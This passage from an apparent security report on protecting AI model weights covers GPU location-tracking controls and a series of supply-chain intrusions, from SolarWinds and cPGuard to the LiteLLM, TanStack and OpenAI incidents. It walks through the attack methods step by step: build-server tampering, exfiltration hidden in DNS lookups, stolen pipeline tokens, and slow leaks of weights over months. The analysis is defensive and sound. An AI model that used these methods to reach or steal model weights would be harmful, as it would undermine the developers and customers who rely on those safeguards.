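On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to use the service, which had been optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it estimates location from server data and signal delay. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers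 who refuse.

Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and can read its code, so it is not a hidden control. But it adds another update channel to machines that may hold model weights. The agent only reads data today, but an intruder who corrupted its release pipeline could ship a version that did more. The cloud service also collects an inventory of customers' GPUs and their firmware, which would help a spy choose targets.

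### Can a control be safe from attackers?

Supporters of location checks argue that the necessary parts already exist. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that modern GPUs can prove their identity, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100. Infobae cites a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, which found that signals from the chip are also the cheapest option. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

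NVIDIA argued in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a built-in shutdown switch would be a permanent weakness that customers couldn't remove and attackers would try to take over. Its main example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip's design. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This is stronger evidence that such a control can fail to work than that outsiders can take it over.

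A wiretapping case in Greece is closer to what NVIDIA warned about. Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges had lawful interception functions, which the equipment's maker had built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly used these functions to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

How much this argument counts against a particular proposal depends on what the chip does in response to outside messages.

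| Mechanism | What the chip or server does | What an attacker who subverts it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | Signs a reply to a timed message | Hide a smuggled chip, or learn roughly where chips are |
| Fleet Intelligence | Sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service | Study a customer's machines; run code on them if the agent's updates are corrupted |
| Licence to run | Checks for a valid licence before going online | Stop a cluster by blocking or cancelling licences, or run smuggled chips with forged ones |

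A location check alone doesn't let anyone shut down a chip, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't require a shutdown feature. NVIDIA's objection therefore applies only weakly to the act, though a badly written implementation could still introduce ordinary security flaws. The objection applies much more strongly to a stricter bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before going online. Designers would have to decide whether a chip keeps working when it can't verify its licence. If it does, a smuggler can block the check. If it doesn't, anyone who disrupts the licensing service or steals its signing key could shut down training clusters at many companies at once.

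## Cases from other sectors: protected networks reached through suppliers

Attacks through suppliers are much better documented publicly for power companies, government departments and office software than for AI. Governments, forensic companies or the victims themselves have described several of these intrusions step by step. None of the attacks is known to have reached a training cluster, but the suppliers had much the same kinds of access as an AI developer's suppliers have.

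### Havex and the control-system makers

Industrial control systems are the computers that run turbines, valves and electrical switches. Operators try to keep them off the internet, but the engineers who maintain them still need drivers and tools from the equipment's manufacturers. In June 2014 the Finnish security company F-Secure reported that attackers had exploited this need to spread Havex, a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely.

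The attackers broke into the websites of three suppliers, in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, and replaced the installers there with copies that installed Havex along with the genuine product. They didn't have to tamper with any supplier's source code or build system. Two of the suppliers sold software for managing control systems remotely, and the third made industrial cameras. The security company Symantec found that customers had downloaded one altered installer 250 times before its supplier noticed. Another was available for at least six weeks in 2013, and the third for about ten days in April 2014.

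Havex could load a module that searched the local network for OPC servers and listed what it found for the attackers. These servers pass data between Windows programs and industrial equipment. F-Secure saw no code that tried to control the equipment. But ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for control systems, found in tests that the search could crash common OPC software, so Havex might have disrupted a plant even if its makers only wanted to gather information.

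In 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, for this campaign and a later one. According to the indictment, more than 17,000 devices were infected between 2012 and 2014. That figure also includes devices infected through malicious emails and websites, so it doesn't show how many were infected by an altered installer.

None of these accounts shows Havex getting information out of a network with no outside connection. F-Secure looked for victims among the addresses that had contacted the attackers' servers, a method that can find only machines with some route to the internet. An engineer could have carried an infected installer to a disconnected machine on a USB drive, but Havex couldn't have sent any data back from there.

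### The energy companies and their contractors

The later campaign concentrated on particular energy companies. In March 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI said in a joint alert that it had been under way since at least March 2016. They divided the victims into "staging targets", often small suppliers with weak security, and the intended targets, which trusted those suppliers.

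The attackers took over suppliers' email accounts and wrote to people at the energy companies. *The Wall Street Journal* later traced some of the emails to a 15-person excavation firm in Oregon, whose customers called to ask about a contract it had supposedly sent them. Some messages carried a Word document that fetched its template from a computer the attackers controlled. Windows automatically tried to log in to that computer, sending it a hash of the user's password. The attackers could then guess the password offline, much as an attacker can with the hashes that many BMCs disclose. Where a company didn't require a second proof of identity, the password was enough to log in remotely.

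Once inside, the attackers looked for information about control systems. According to the alert, they reached machines on corporate networks that held data from power plants and copied wiring diagrams, panel layouts and the settings for remote connections to control equipment. DHS investigators also pieced together fragments of screenshots that the attackers had taken of an operator's control screen.

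Accounts differed on how much further the attackers got. In July 2018 Jonathan Homer, a DHS official, told the *Journal* that they had reached the point where they "could have thrown switches". The *Journal* wrote of hundreds of victims and of "air-gapped" networks. DHS then clarified that hundreds of companies had been targets, but that the attackers were known to have entered only one control system, at a very small generating facility whose loss would not have affected the wider grid. The Department of Justice says the attackers entered the business network of Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant in Kansas, but that the computers on that network were not directly connected to control equipment.

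Vendors could connect from outside to the networks the *Journal* called "air-gapped" to update software and diagnose faults. Engineers normally use the term for a network with no outside connection, whereas these networks were isolated except for restricted vendor access. The attackers stole what they needed to use that access. This is good evidence that a capable state will work through small contractors to reach an isolated network, but weak evidence that it can cross a real air gap.

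### SolarWinds, from build server to chosen victims

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's servers and network equipment and often holds their passwords. In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into Orion's updates. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Reports by SolarWinds and the security companies CrowdStrike and FireEye give an unusually complete account of the attack.

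1. The attackers had access to SolarWinds' network by September 2019, and possibly by that January. They rehearsed by adding harmless code to Orion, which went out to customers in October.
2. In February 2020 they installed a program on the build server that checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. When it was, the program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish, and put the original back. It first checked that the original was the version it expected, because a failed build would have made the engineers look.
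3. SolarWinds signed the result and, from late March, published it as a normal update.
4. On a customer's server the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks. It then checked for security tools and looked up an internet name under a domain the attackers owned. The name contained a coded version of the customer's own network name.
5. The attackers could see from these lookups who had installed the update. They told the backdoor to shut down at most organisations. At a few, they directed it to a second server, which sent instructions and further tools.
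6. In the networks they had chosen, they stole passwords and in some cases the key that signs login tokens. With that key they could pose as any user and read email in Microsoft's cloud.

The source code that SolarWinds' programmers saw stayed clean throughout, and the signature on the compromised update was genuine. Code signing does not protect against an altered build server, because the server adds the malicious code before the company signs the software. The attack worked against a company with a normal release process.

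SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of Orion. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had entered the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, well under 1% of the 18,000. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had entered fewer than 100 customers' networks through Orion, since they had also used other routes. Many early headlines described all 18,000 customers as victims.

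For an organisation of interest to a foreign intelligence service, the chance of a real intrusion after installing the update was much higher than the low overall percentage suggests. The attackers chose their targets after seeing the list of installations, and they picked government departments, technology companies and security firms.

FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the compromise in December, more than eight months after the first malicious release. It noticed that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account, and traced the intrusion back to Orion. *Wired* reported in 2023 that the Department of Justice had already seen odd traffic from a trial copy of Orion in May 2020 and had asked SolarWinds for help, but the investigation found no explanation. The attackers removed their program from the build server in June, six months before FireEye's discovery.

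On a network with no outside connection, the backdoor would have installed itself and then done nothing, because it needed a reply from outside. But its first message was only a request to look up a domain name. Many organisations let internal machines send such requests to a local server, which passes them on to the internet. A machine that cannot open a web page may therefore still be able to send out small amounts of data in these requests.

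### cPGuard: 2,950 servers in little over an hour

The SVR needed patience and skill because it wanted its update to look genuine for months. The attacker who targeted cPGuard in November 2026 was in more of a hurry. cPGuard, a security program that OPSSHIELD makes for Linux web servers, updates automatically.

Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) gives the fullest account of the attack. On 1 November the attacker registered with OPSSHIELD under a false name and installed a free trial of cPGuard to study how it communicates with the company. About 90 minutes later the attacker sent specially constructed requests to the billing website, and within minutes could run commands on the billing and licensing server. The attacker copied the contact details and hashed passwords of about 7,900 customers.

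The attacker then compromised the update channel, having obtained a key to the online storage from which customers' servers fetch updates. Between 02:04 and 02:09 UTC on 2 November, the attacker uploaded eight false versions of cPGuard. Over the following 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 servers downloaded one and ran it as root, the Linux account with full control of a machine. By then, roughly ten hours had passed since the first probe. cPGuard checks for updates at intervals, so servers that did not check during those 70 minutes did not download a false version.

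The attacker did not have to compromise the source code or the build server. Code signing with a key kept elsewhere should have stopped the false files, but the servers accepted them, so cPGuard evidently had no effective check of this kind.

The false update was a short script that collected password hashes, database passwords, administrators' keys for logging in to other machines, cloud storage keys, and the administrator's command history, which can contain passwords. It also left a hidden way to regain root access. According to an earlier statement by OPSSHIELD, the script sent the data to the company's own licensing server, where the attacker could retrieve it later. This traffic would have looked like cPGuard's usual connections to OPSSHIELD to a hosting company watching its network.

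Again, the number of installations is a poor measure of what the attacker got. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that 32 of the collected files are confirmed to have left OPSSHIELD's server. The attacker also logged in to some customers' machines by hand, and OPSSHIELD advised those customers to rebuild them from backups made before 1 November. But any of the 2,950 servers may have had its keys stolen, so all of the customers have to replace their keys. The lack of proof that a file was copied is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the attacker controlled the machine it was on.

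OPSSHIELD says in its *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) that it detected the attack within 12 hours. That is much faster than in the SolarWinds case, but the script had finished running on most servers long before then. OPSSHIELD still doesn't know how the attacker got the storage key. Its logs did not record the request that first gave the attacker control of the billing server, so that part of the account may never be complete. The company suspects that AI tools helped the attacker, based only on how quickly the attack moved.

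### A support key at the US Treasury

Some suppliers can reach a customer's machines without shipping any code. BeyondTrust, an American company, sells a service that lets support staff see and control a user's computer remotely. The US Treasury used it to support staff in its central offices.

On 8 December 2024 BeyondTrust told the Treasury that an intruder had a key the company used to secure the service. In a letter to the Senate on 30 December, the Treasury said the key let the intruder override the service's protections, connect to employees' workstations and open unclassified documents on them. The Treasury attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which China denied. In January 2025 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

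BeyondTrust's investigation found that the intruder had used a previously unknown flaw in another supplier's application to get into one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts and steal the key. The intruder then used it against a separate account that ran the support service. The attack affected seventeen customers. BeyondTrust had noticed unusual behaviour on 2 December and confirmed it on 5 December.

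Bloomberg, citing an internal Treasury report, said the intruders compromised more than 400 computers and accessed over 3,000 files, including fewer than 50 from the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary. They did not get into the department's email or classified systems. A support tool gives its user the rights of the person being helped. Those rights cover mostly documents on an ordinary office computer, but the same tool would be much more valuable to an intruder on an engineer's computer with an open session to a cluster.

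### ConnectWise and the stolen application identities

A single support company may look after hundreds of clients, so a break-in at the maker of its tools can spread first to the support company and then to its clients. In a 2021 attack on one such tool, made by Kaseya, a ransomware gang compromised 60 direct customers and then about 1,500 businesses that depended on them, according to The Record. Not every flaw in these tools has such wide effects. When attackers exploited N-central, another management product, in August 2026, the security company Sophos found only one victim among its own customers. In that case, the attackers went straight from the management server to a backup server and the machines that control every user's login.

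More than 100,000 support companies use software from ConnectWise, which suffered an attack of this type in October 2026. Its Cloud Backup service copies clients' email, files and chats from Microsoft 365 so they can be restored later. According to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026), an administrator at each client approves the backup application once. The application then has its own identity in that client's tenant, the client's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, and can read and write data there without anybody signing in. ConnectWise held a single credential that worked for every client.

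On 15 October someone used that credential from a rented server. Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the security company Huntress saw sign-ins to one tenant after another, a few seconds apart and in a fixed order. In one tenant, hours before the main sweep, a second ConnectWise application made itself a global administrator, with control of the whole tenant. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted applications, one of which belonged to Huntress. Cancelling the stolen ConnectWise credential would not have removed the new ones.

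Even defenders who were watching had trouble telling the attack from normal service. Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 other organisations, and concluded that this was probably ConnectWise's own automation. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that ConnectWise cannot see into its customers' tenants, so it could not settle the question either. When the article was published, ConnectWise had not explained how the credential was stolen.

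On 21 October Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it has followed since 2021 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. ConnectWise agreed, partly because of Microsoft's evidence, but the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*). Microsoft said the group had used ARTEX, an open-source program in which AI agents carry out a break-in, from finding targets to copying data, with little human help.

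### What Microsoft's numbers count

Reports of the ConnectWise attack give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | Who counted | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 tenants | Microsoft | Attempted sign-ins |
| Almost 1,000 tenants | Huntress | Sign-in activity from the attackers' address |
| More than 300 of those | Huntress | Successful sign-ins |
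| 162 tenants | Huntress, by 16 October | Unauthorised sign-ins confirmed by then |
| "Many organizations" | Microsoft | Lasting privileged access, across the group's whole campaign |
| None published | | Tenants from which the attackers copied data |

Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies' secrets at risk* reported the successful sign-ins as more than 300 compromised organisations. The alarm was reasonable, because a successful sign-in gave the attackers the ability to read a client's mail, but Microsoft cautioned that a sign-in doesn't show that they read or copied anything. The figure of 2,250 tenants is even further from a count of victims. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft's post as saying that the group used ARTEX to "attempt to sign-in to" those tenants. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise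 supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) instead quotes the word "reach", which is easy to mistake for success.

The figure of 2,900 a minute is harder to interpret because Microsoft's post uses it for two different operations. The sentence about the 2,250 tenants gives it as the rate of sign-in attempts, while a more detailed passage gives it as the peak rate of a password spray, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the spray ran from 10 to 14 October against 327 accounts at eight organisations. It peaked on 11 October and produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones.

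The figure of 2,900 attempts a minute almost certainly belongs to the spray, because that passage gives it with a date, a total and a list of targets. At that speed, one attempt at each of 2,250 tenants would take about 47 seconds, but Huntress watched the sweep continue for more than two hours. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the stolen credentials of four applications at one point produced over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, or about 50 a minute. Microsoft's summary sentence seems to have combined the number of tenants in the sweep with the peak speed of the spray.

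The AI agents' fastest work was guessing passwords, and it failed completely. The successful part of the attack depended on a credential that already opened every client's tenant, and a simple script could have tried it on a list of clients. The agents may have mattered more afterwards. Microsoft says that in some tenants they explored the directory, added credentials and changed privileged roles, and that in several attacks the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. A supplier that takes a day to notice a stolen credential would be too slow to stop an attack like that.

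Huntress saw attempts on 16 tenants in fields such as national security, trade and critical minerals. All failed, mostly because those organisations had never installed the ConnectWise application. ConnectWise responded to the breach by switching off its customers' Cloud Backup service on 17 October and, according to its *Latest Advisories* (2026), did not finish restoring it until 19 November. Customers had to approve a replacement application before their backups resumed. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes the company's warning that disconnecting the old application doesn't undo changes the attackers had made in a tenant.

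### From these networks to an AI cluster

Suppliers have similar access to AI systems. An AI cluster runs monitoring programs that cover every server, like Orion, and programs that update themselves with full rights, like cPGuard. A support firm can control its engineers' laptops. Developers also keep copies of model weights in cloud storage and give applications permission to read them. A thief who stole the identity of one of these applications could take the weights without attacking the training cluster. The cPGuard script would have been dangerous on an AI developer's server for the same reason, since it searched for the keys that open such storage. Attackers have already used malicious updates to AI software to steal such keys.

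Stealing a model's weights can mean moving far more data than was taken from the Treasury. If each of the roughly 3,000 Treasury files was a megabyte in size, they totaled 3 gigabytes, a thousandth of a 3-terabyte set of weights. An attacker who had 70 minutes, as in the cPGuard case, and a steady connection of one gigabit per second could move only about half a terabyte. A transfer at that speed should also stand out on a network that normally sends little data to the outside.

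However, an attacker with enough time can steal a large file over a slow connection. The SolarWinds attackers had more than eight months between the first malicious update and discovery. In that time, a hidden program sending one megabit per second, less than a video call uses, could transfer nearly 3 terabytes. It would have to keep the connection open for months, and the model would be older by the end. Still, a developer can't assume that large files are safe because of their size, and has to limit and monitor the total data leaving its network over months as well as minutes.

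None of this limits an attacker who wants to alter or disrupt a model. The cPGuard script copied files, but it could just as easily have deleted or changed them.

A power company's control network changes slowly, and its operators can sometimes use one-way links that let measurements out and nothing in. A training cluster can't rely on such links because it constantly needs new code and data. However, an AI developer can confine its model weights to a few guarded machines, whereas a company's email has to be accessible to all the staff who use it.

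When a developer describes a cluster as isolated, the energy cases suggest asking whether any supplier can log in, whether the cluster's machines can look up outside domain names, and who brings in the updates. If a supplier can log in, the cluster's isolation depends on how well that supplier guards its passwords. SolarWinds is a reason to ask even when the developer is only one of a supplier's thousands of customers, because an attacker who can see the customer list will probably look for the AI company first.

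## Malicious updates to AI software

An early case of a malicious update affected the nightly build of PyTorch, an open-source library that many developers use to train AI models, in December 2022. The nightly build is a test version that the project publishes every day. On Linux, it needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software, and the standard installer downloaded the PyPI copy instead. People who installed the nightly build on Linux with that installer between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package.

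The package collected the machine's settings, which often include passwords, along with login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out inside domain-name lookups, as the SolarWinds backdoor did with its first message. It skipped files larger than about 100 kilobytes, so it could not have taken a large model's weights. Someone who claimed responsibility described the attack as security research.

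More recent attacks on AI software have also mostly targeted credentials. The severity of an attack depends on whether the attacker's code ran on a machine, whether it stole credentials, and whether anyone used those credentials to reach model weights or a training system.

### A security scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call AI models from many companies in a single format. An organisation can also run it as a gateway, a server that forwards all of the organisation's requests to AI services. The gateway has to hold the keys to those services, which makes it an attractive target for credential theft.

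The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with the compromise of Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their release pipelines. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) describes how a hacking group called TeamPCP exploited a badly configured automated job on GitHub, where Trivy's developers keep their code, and stole an access token. About three weeks later, the group used the token to attach malicious code to 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component. Pipelines that used any of those labels then ran the attackers' code.

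LiteLLM's pipeline was one of them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and technology chief, lists three weaknesses that let the compromised scanner lead to a malicious release. The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use. All its steps ran in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets were permanent passwords, so they still worked after the scan ended.

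On 24 March the attackers used these credentials to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup file, which Python runs whenever it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an internet address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

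PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its build used fixed versions of its components. Some people who had never chosen LiteLLM were at risk because other AI tools install it automatically.

Three days later, TeamPCP published malicious versions of a toolkit for Telnyx's AI voice agents. In Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026), Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs says the group most likely got the password for publishing the toolkit through LiteLLM. If anyone with that password had installed the malicious LiteLLM, the group already had the password. Raj infers the source partly from the timing and has no record of the theft, but the two pieces of malware shared an encryption key, which ties them to the same group.

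The Telnyx malware was more dangerous to clusters than to single machines. If it found a Kubernetes token, it tried to start a program with full rights on every server in the cluster. Many AI companies train models on Kubernetes clusters, but no public report describes this step succeeding on an AI company's cluster.

### How many organisations the March attack exposed

In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the March attack had affected about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build and release pipelines. Those potentially affected include NVIDIA, Samsung, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) includes CloudSEK's warning that the figures, which don't count confirmed thefts, are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification.

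Another company, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. This total is close to CloudSEK's, but the two companies may have worked from the same stolen data. A company's domain could also appear in the archive because a contractor had an account with the company, so its presence doesn't prove that anyone broke into the company's own systems.

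The figure for pipelines is harder to accept. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week in October, or roughly 90,000 in an average 40 minutes, and many of those would be for older versions. The estimate can be right only if each download served several pipelines or CloudSEK also counted pipelines that the stolen credentials could reach. Estimates of the volume of stolen data differ even more. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites 195 terabytes, over a thousand times the size of Hudson Rock's archive.

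Mercor, a contractor that recruits specialists to write and grade training data for AI developers, told TechCrunch at the end of March that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. An extortion group claimed to have Mercor's data, and *Wired* reported in April that Meta had paused its work with the company. A data contractor can know a lot about what its customers are teaching their models, which would be valuable to a rival developer. But it does not need to hold the finished weights to do this work, and no public account describes anyone stealing weights through Mercor.

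### LiteLLM again, through its own pipeline

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, began replacing permanent passwords with temporary ones, and started signing its container images. In October, an attacker bypassed these protections by taking control of the pipeline.

LiteLLM's first statements blamed one of its own servers, which was open to the internet and had GitHub tokens in its logs. LiteLLM (2026) has since warned that parts of those statements were wrong or incomplete, and treats its account of 23 October as the authoritative one. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the sequence in that account:

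1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to the company's Agent Platform, which it uses to run AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and noted that its keys needed cancelling, but they never cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights.
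3. The same day, the attacker used those rights to run two jobs that copied the tokens of two more engineers. The attacker deleted the records of both jobs within minutes.
4. On 21 October the attacker overrode the protections on the release pipeline and pointed it at a lookalike code repository, under the name Berri-AI instead of BerriAI.
5. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and infected container images followed seven minutes later.
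6. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the records of the release.

Releases normally needed approval from a special account that worked only from one physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. GitHub treats whoever holds an engineer's token as that engineer, so an attacker with two engineers' tokens could start and approve a release alone.

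The two LiteLLM attacks call for different defences. In March the attackers uploaded their own files from outside the pipeline, and a signature check could have exposed them if LiteLLM had been signing its packages. In October the company's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. The build records named the lookalike repository, but a customer would have had to notice one extra hyphen. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so a thief can no longer copy it, but this change alone wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the pipeline.

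An outside researcher reported the release 27 minutes after it appeared. PyPI blocked it at 13:23, but the infected container images stayed available until 14:20. LiteLLM's enterprise customers, who get their copies from a private registry, were not affected.

The October malware looked for much the same credentials as the March version, plus the login files of AI coding assistants. It also tried to read the keys and model settings stored in LiteLLM gateway databases, but the researchers who analysed it could not say whether this worked against any particular gateway.

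The security company Wiz saw the attacker in this case testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the malware had sent them out. The attacker checked whether the keys gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them, and in a few environments then listed users and their permissions. Wiz linked the activity to a type of fraud in which criminals run AI models at a victim's expense. Such a key lets its holder send requests to a model, but Bedrock doesn't normally give customers the models' weights.

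### TanStack's genuine release pipeline

TanStack is a collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. It isn't AI software, but AI developers also build web applications. In May 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of TanStack packages without stealing a password. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's account of the attack.

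On 10 May the attacker proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automated job processed such proposals with more rights than a stranger's code should have. The attacker's code used those rights to plant files in a cache, a store of files that TanStack's automated jobs shared to save time. When the maintainers later accepted unrelated changes, the release pipeline loaded the planted files. The malicious code then took a temporary publishing token from the pipeline's memory and released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, exactly two per package according to GitLab.

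LiteLLM adopted temporary tokens after it was attacked in March because stolen ones soon expire. Temporary tokens didn't protect TanStack because the attacker's code was already running inside a job that could request one. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the malicious packages also carried valid provenance records at SLSA level 3. RAND would require that level at SL4.

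Outside researchers spotted the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack admitted that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some of the project's tests.

The malware was a worm, a program that spreads itself. It ran as soon as a developer installed an infected package, stole that developer's credentials, and tried to publish infected versions of any packages the developer maintained. It could also add itself to the settings of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so that it ran again each time the developer opened either one, even if the infected package had been deleted.

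The same campaign compromised packages from two AI companies, Guardrails AI and the French model developer Mistral AI. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Microsoft found that version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python library downloaded another program as soon as a user's code loaded the library. The attackers named this program "transformers", which is also the name of a popular AI library, so it would have looked ordinary on an AI developer's machine. Mistral's customers use the Python library to send requests to its models, so an infected copy put them at risk, but it is not evidence that anyone accessed Mistral's own model weights.

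### What the attackers took from OpenAI

The TanStack malware ran on two OpenAI employees' devices. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) describes unauthorised access to some of the internal source-code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had copied "limited credential material" from these repositories, but no other information or code.

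OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials. OpenAI didn't mention model weights separately in its statement, but they would presumably count as intellectual property. An outside forensics firm took part in the investigation, which makes the findings more credible, though the statement contains no logs that others could check.

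The repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. An attacker with one of these could sign a fake ChatGPT app to make it appear to come from OpenAI. The company found no malicious software signed this way, but it doesn't say clearly whether the attackers copied the certificates. It replaced them as a precaution and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. Cancelling the old certificate at once could have stopped people from opening newly downloaded copies of the existing apps. In the meantime OpenAI blocked new notarisations, the Apple approvals that a Mac checks for before opening an app, so a Mac would reject a newly made fake by default.

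Mac users had recently had to update their OpenAI apps because of an earlier attack. On 31 March, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. The job had access to the signing certificate. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the malware probably didn't copy the certificate, because of when it ran and when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and gave users until 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack, to update.

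Attackers hijacked the account of a developer of the Axios library and used it to publish the malicious versions. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library.

OpenAI traced the March incident to its own configuration. The signing job used a version label that could change and accepted new packages as soon as they appeared. The company then began introducing a waiting period for new packages, but the two devices that the TanStack malware infected had not yet received the new settings.

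The Axios incident did less confirmed damage than the TanStack attack, but it came closer to OpenAI's release pipeline. An attacker who controlled a signing job might have been able to sign altered apps and send them to OpenAI's users, much as the SolarWinds attackers did with Orion. OpenAI checked its published software and found no unauthorised changes.

### PyTorch Lightning, MemOS and Tensorlake

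PyTorch Lightning is closer to model training than LiteLLM or TanStack, because developers use it to organise and run their training code. On 30 April 2026, attackers who had taken over its publisher account released two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that the code gathered developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages. Inside a training job, the malicious code would normally have the same rights as the training program, which can read and change the model's weights. No AI developer has publicly reported that either version reached a training cluster or altered a model.

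In September attackers compromised MemOS, a framework that gives language models and AI agents a memory. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that MemOS's JavaScript and Python packages both contained programs that stole developers' secrets.

The attack on Tensorlake shows the limits of isolating AI agents. Tensorlake runs agents and AI-written code in sandboxes, isolated from the rest of a system. On 8 October, researchers found a malicious release of the package that developers install to use the service. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) connects the release to the Shai-Hulud family of worms. The attackers didn't have to break the sandbox, because their code ran during installation, on the developer's own computer or server.

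Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication, according to *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 in 11 minutes, so there were probably few victims.

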